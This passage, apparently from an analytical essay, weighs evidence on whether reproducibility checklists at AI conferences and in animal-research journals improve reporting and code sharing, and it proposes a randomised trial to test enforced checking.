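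The results for NeurIPS alone look better, since five of its seven slopes rose. The increase for hardware is especially large, and hardware was the only item to improve faster at all five conferences. With seven items, there is about a 20% chance that at least one would do this by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for a change as large as the one at NeurIPS. A checklist could plausibly have this effect, because an author can look up the name of a processor and add it in a minute. Part of the increase may be an artefact, though, because NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with each paper, and the language model may sometimes have counted an answer on the form.

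Other errors could affect the results for all five conferences. The language model read only the plain text, so it could miss details in figures and supplements. It also counted partial code the same as complete code.

### How the 64% estimate works

Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but they didn't try to reproduce any of them. They combined the sharing rates with the success rates of 86% and 33% from the study of 22 papers discussed earlier. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both code and data, and another 27% used open data without sharing code. The estimate is therefore

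0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

The two 64% figures match by coincidence.

Those two success rates are very uncertain. Using the low ends of their 95% confidence intervals (49% and 15%) would give an estimate of 35%, and the high ends (97% and 58%) would give 78%. Coakley and colleagues write that papers with private data can be excluded, but the formula effectively counts those papers (9%) as failures. Leaving them out of the total would raise the estimate to about 70%.

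The formula also assumes that a given kind of sharing is as useful in 2024 as it was in 2014. If a conference pressures reluctant authors into posting incomplete code, the estimate will rise even if nobody can reproduce the results. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that checklists improve reproducibility. Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain.

### The fall in code sharing in 2025

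More recent figures suggest that code sharing has stopped improving. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined more than 55,000 papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. Their software looked for a code link in each paper, tried to download the repository and used a language model to check what it contained. They report that code sharing declined markedly at all five conferences in 2025. The following shares for each conference's last two editions are calculated from their counts.

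| Conference | Editions compared | Papers with training code | Papers with training or test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 2024 and 2025 | 43% → 39% | 46% → 44% |
| ICCV | 2023 and 2025 | 46% → 35% | 48% → 41% |
| ICLR | 2024 and 2025 | 49% → 47% | 53% → 53% |
| ICML | 2024 and 2025 | 41% → 39% | 44% → 44% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 and 2025 | 47% → 36% | 51% → 49% |

The share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences, but the share with any code was flat at ICLR and ICML. Outsiders usually need the training code to check how a model was produced.

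The size of the fall in code sharing at NeurIPS is uncertain because the number of links that failed to download rose from 858 to 2,067 in one year. Some authors may have linked to repositories they never made public, but the software may also have misclassified other web addresses as code links. Even so, a compulsory checklist evidently doesn't guarantee that code sharing will keep rising.

Checking repositories also gives a lower figure for code sharing than looking for links. Hicsonmez and colleagues could download and identify code for about half of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Coakley and colleagues counted any mention of a code link and found one in 69% of papers. Their figure excludes theoretical papers and includes AAAI and IJCAI, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

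### Randomised evidence from animal research

No study of the AI conference checklists described so far used random assignment, but a trial in animal research did. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes this trial, called IICARus, which tested a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments.

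Researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015 to two groups. In one group, the journal asked authors to complete a reporting checklist and give the page where they had reported each item. If they didn't, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed anyway. The other group followed the usual process. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, editors and reviewers didn't know a trial was taking place.

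The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors scored each one against the 38 parts of the guidelines without knowing which group it was in, and a third settled their disagreements. No manuscript in either group fully complied. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant requirements under the usual process and 39.5% with the checklist.

Compliance improved significantly on only one of the 38 requirements. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Authors can easily add such details after an experiment. The share reporting all four measures considered most important for judging an experiment, including randomisation and blinding, was 1.5% among papers handled as usual and 0.9% in the checklist group.

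Full compliance was a very demanding primary outcome, because a paper could improve greatly and still fail. The trial was also too small to detect small improvements in individual requirements. Of the 38 requirements, 29 were more common with the checklist, six were less common and three were essentially unchanged. This suggests a small general benefit, although the requirements aren't independent. The share of papers stating whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, but Hair and colleagues didn't plan this comparison in advance or test its significance.

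The checklist also delayed publication slightly. The median time in the editorial office was nine days with it and six days without.

Other medical evidence is more favourable, but less rigorous. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review that linked CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, to more complete reporting. Hair and colleagues agree that journals' support for such guidelines seems to have helped, but say it is often unclear what those journals did to promote compliance. Two findings they cite suggest that firmer policies work better. Reporting improved more at ten *Nature* journals that required a checklist when authors revised their papers than at similar journals without one. Another study found a significant improvement when someone checked compliance during peer review.

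### A study that measured reproduction

In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) went beyond reporting and tested whether people could get published code to work. In 47 sessions, each participant tried to run one method from computational social science, such as finding the topics in a collection of texts. One group used public repositories with their original instructions. Another used repositories whose instructions the researchers had improved with a checklist. A third used improved repositories with the necessary software already installed online.

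| | Original instructions | Improved instructions | Improved instructions and installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Participants who completed the task | 72.2% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| Errors per session | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Requests for help per session | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Participants who could compare their output with a reference | 22.2% | 63.2% | 20.0% |

Completion rates rose in the expected order, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.462). The study would have needed about 180 people in each group to reliably detect an increase from 72% to 84%. Errors caused by the repository fell significantly when the software was already installed, but not with better instructions alone.

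Completing the task meant getting the code to run, and the researchers didn't check the output against the claims in the original papers. They had also confirmed beforehand that all 20 repositories worked, so the success rates are probably higher than for a random sample. The groups used different repositories, and some may have been harder than others. Specialists applied the checklist carefully in this study, and an author who fills in a form just before a deadline may not produce instructions as good as theirs.

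The results still show that a clear description and working software can help in different ways. Installed software prevented most errors, but participants with the software often couldn't tell whether their output was right, because several methods came without reference results.

### Other explanations and the case for enforcement

These studies differ widely in how much they can tell us about checklists.

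| Study | What it measured | Design | Strength as evidence about checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineau and colleagues | Authors' answers, code availability and reviewers' opinions | Before and after, with a new code policy in the same year | Weak |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Authors' answers, compared with the contents of 50 older papers | Before and after, with different measurements | Weak |
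| Coakley and colleagues | Contents of papers | Trends before and after at five conferences | Moderate |
| Hair and colleagues | Contents of papers | Randomised trial with blinded assessors | Strong, but for an unchecked form in another field |
| Momeni and colleagues | Whether people could run the code | Three groups with different repositories | Weak for completion, moderate for errors |

None of them measured whether the papers' claims were correct or whether anyone made a better decision as a result.

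The strongest rival explanation for the improvement in AI papers is the existing trend. Code sharing at NeurIPS was already growing by about five points a year before 2019, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably overstate the checklist's effect. Self-selection, which Coakley and colleagues couldn't control for, could also explain some of the improvement. If authors who can't share code avoid conferences that ask about it, reporting at those conferences improves without any author changing their behaviour. Better tools may also have helped, since free software now records training runs automatically, which makes details such as settings and hardware easier to report. Coakley and colleagues suggest studying the arrival of AI coding assistants in the same way.

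One would also expect a form that nobody checks to have a weak effect. In the animal research trial, the checklist made little difference even though 301 of the 332 accepted papers in its group came with a completed form, because the information often wasn't in the paper itself. If an editor had returned each paper with a list of what was missing, the authors would have had to add it or explain its absence. This may be why reporting seemed to improve more where someone did check.

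It isn't settled whether enforcing checklists helps. The favourable results that Hair and colleagues cite may have other explanations, such as differences between journals. The conference data doesn't show a clear pattern. NeurIPS and AAAI both required a form, but slopes rose for five of the seven kinds of information at NeurIPS and only one at AAAI. They rose for four at IJCAI, which published a checklist without collecting the answers.

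Enforcement also requires questions that different checkers will answer the same way. In the animal research trial, assessors almost always agreed on whether the title named the species. They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the authors had stated the unit of analysis for a statistical test. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter checklists that focus on the most important items.

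Software could do some of the checking. On a random sample of 160 papers, the language model used by Coakley and colleagues had F1 scores above 0.9 for six of the nine features they tested, and about 0.8 for software versions and data splits. But a program that looks for a code link will accept a link to an empty repository. In 2024, 565 of the 2,621 downloadable repositories linked in NeurIPS papers contained neither training nor test code. Authors who know about an automated check could also add a sentence that passes the check without helping anyone reproduce the result.

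### A trial that a conference could run

A large conference could test enforcement directly with a randomised trial. It would be simplest to assign papers just after acceptance, when the trial can't affect which papers get in. Authors in one group would complete the checklist as usual. In the other group, a trained checker would compare every "yes" with the paper and its code, send the authors a list of gaps, and approve the final version only when they had filled each gap or given a good reason for it. Papers that share an author should go into the same group, because an author who receives a list of gaps for one paper may improve the others too.

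The primary outcome should be the share of papers whose main result an independent team can reproduce. Before assignment, the organisers would choose one central result from each paper and set a tolerance and a time limit. The teams wouldn't know which group a paper was in. A result they couldn't reproduce within the time limit would count as a failure, even if the code was missing. The organisers would register these rules in advance.

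The number of papers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. If checking raised the rate from 50% to 65%, the trial would need about 167 papers per group, and somewhat more to allow for shared authors. At 40 hours per paper, the limit in the earlier study of 22 papers, testing 334 papers would take about 13,400 hours, or roughly seven years of work for one person. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but a conference could spread it across a few hundred people.

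AI agents would be cheaper but less sensitive. Suppose they can reproduce only 30% of the results that a human team could. The rates of 50% and 65% would then shrink to 15% and 19.5%, and the trial would need about 1,100 papers per group. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so a trial of that size is possible. At the $12 per attempt reported for the agents tested on NeurIPS papers, the agent runs would cost about $26,000. The checkers and the auditing of the agents' reports would add to that cost.

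The organisers could use the same trial to measure other outcomes on a smaller sample. Blinded readers could record which items each final paper reports, and separate teams could test some of the claims on new data. To find out whether decisions improve, the organisers could ask researchers to read a paper from one of the groups and say whether they would build on its method, then compare their answers with the results on new data. Assignment happens after acceptance, so the trial would not measure any effect on how researchers plan and run their experiments. To measure that, the organisers would have to assign research teams months earlier and tell them at the start that someone would check their work.
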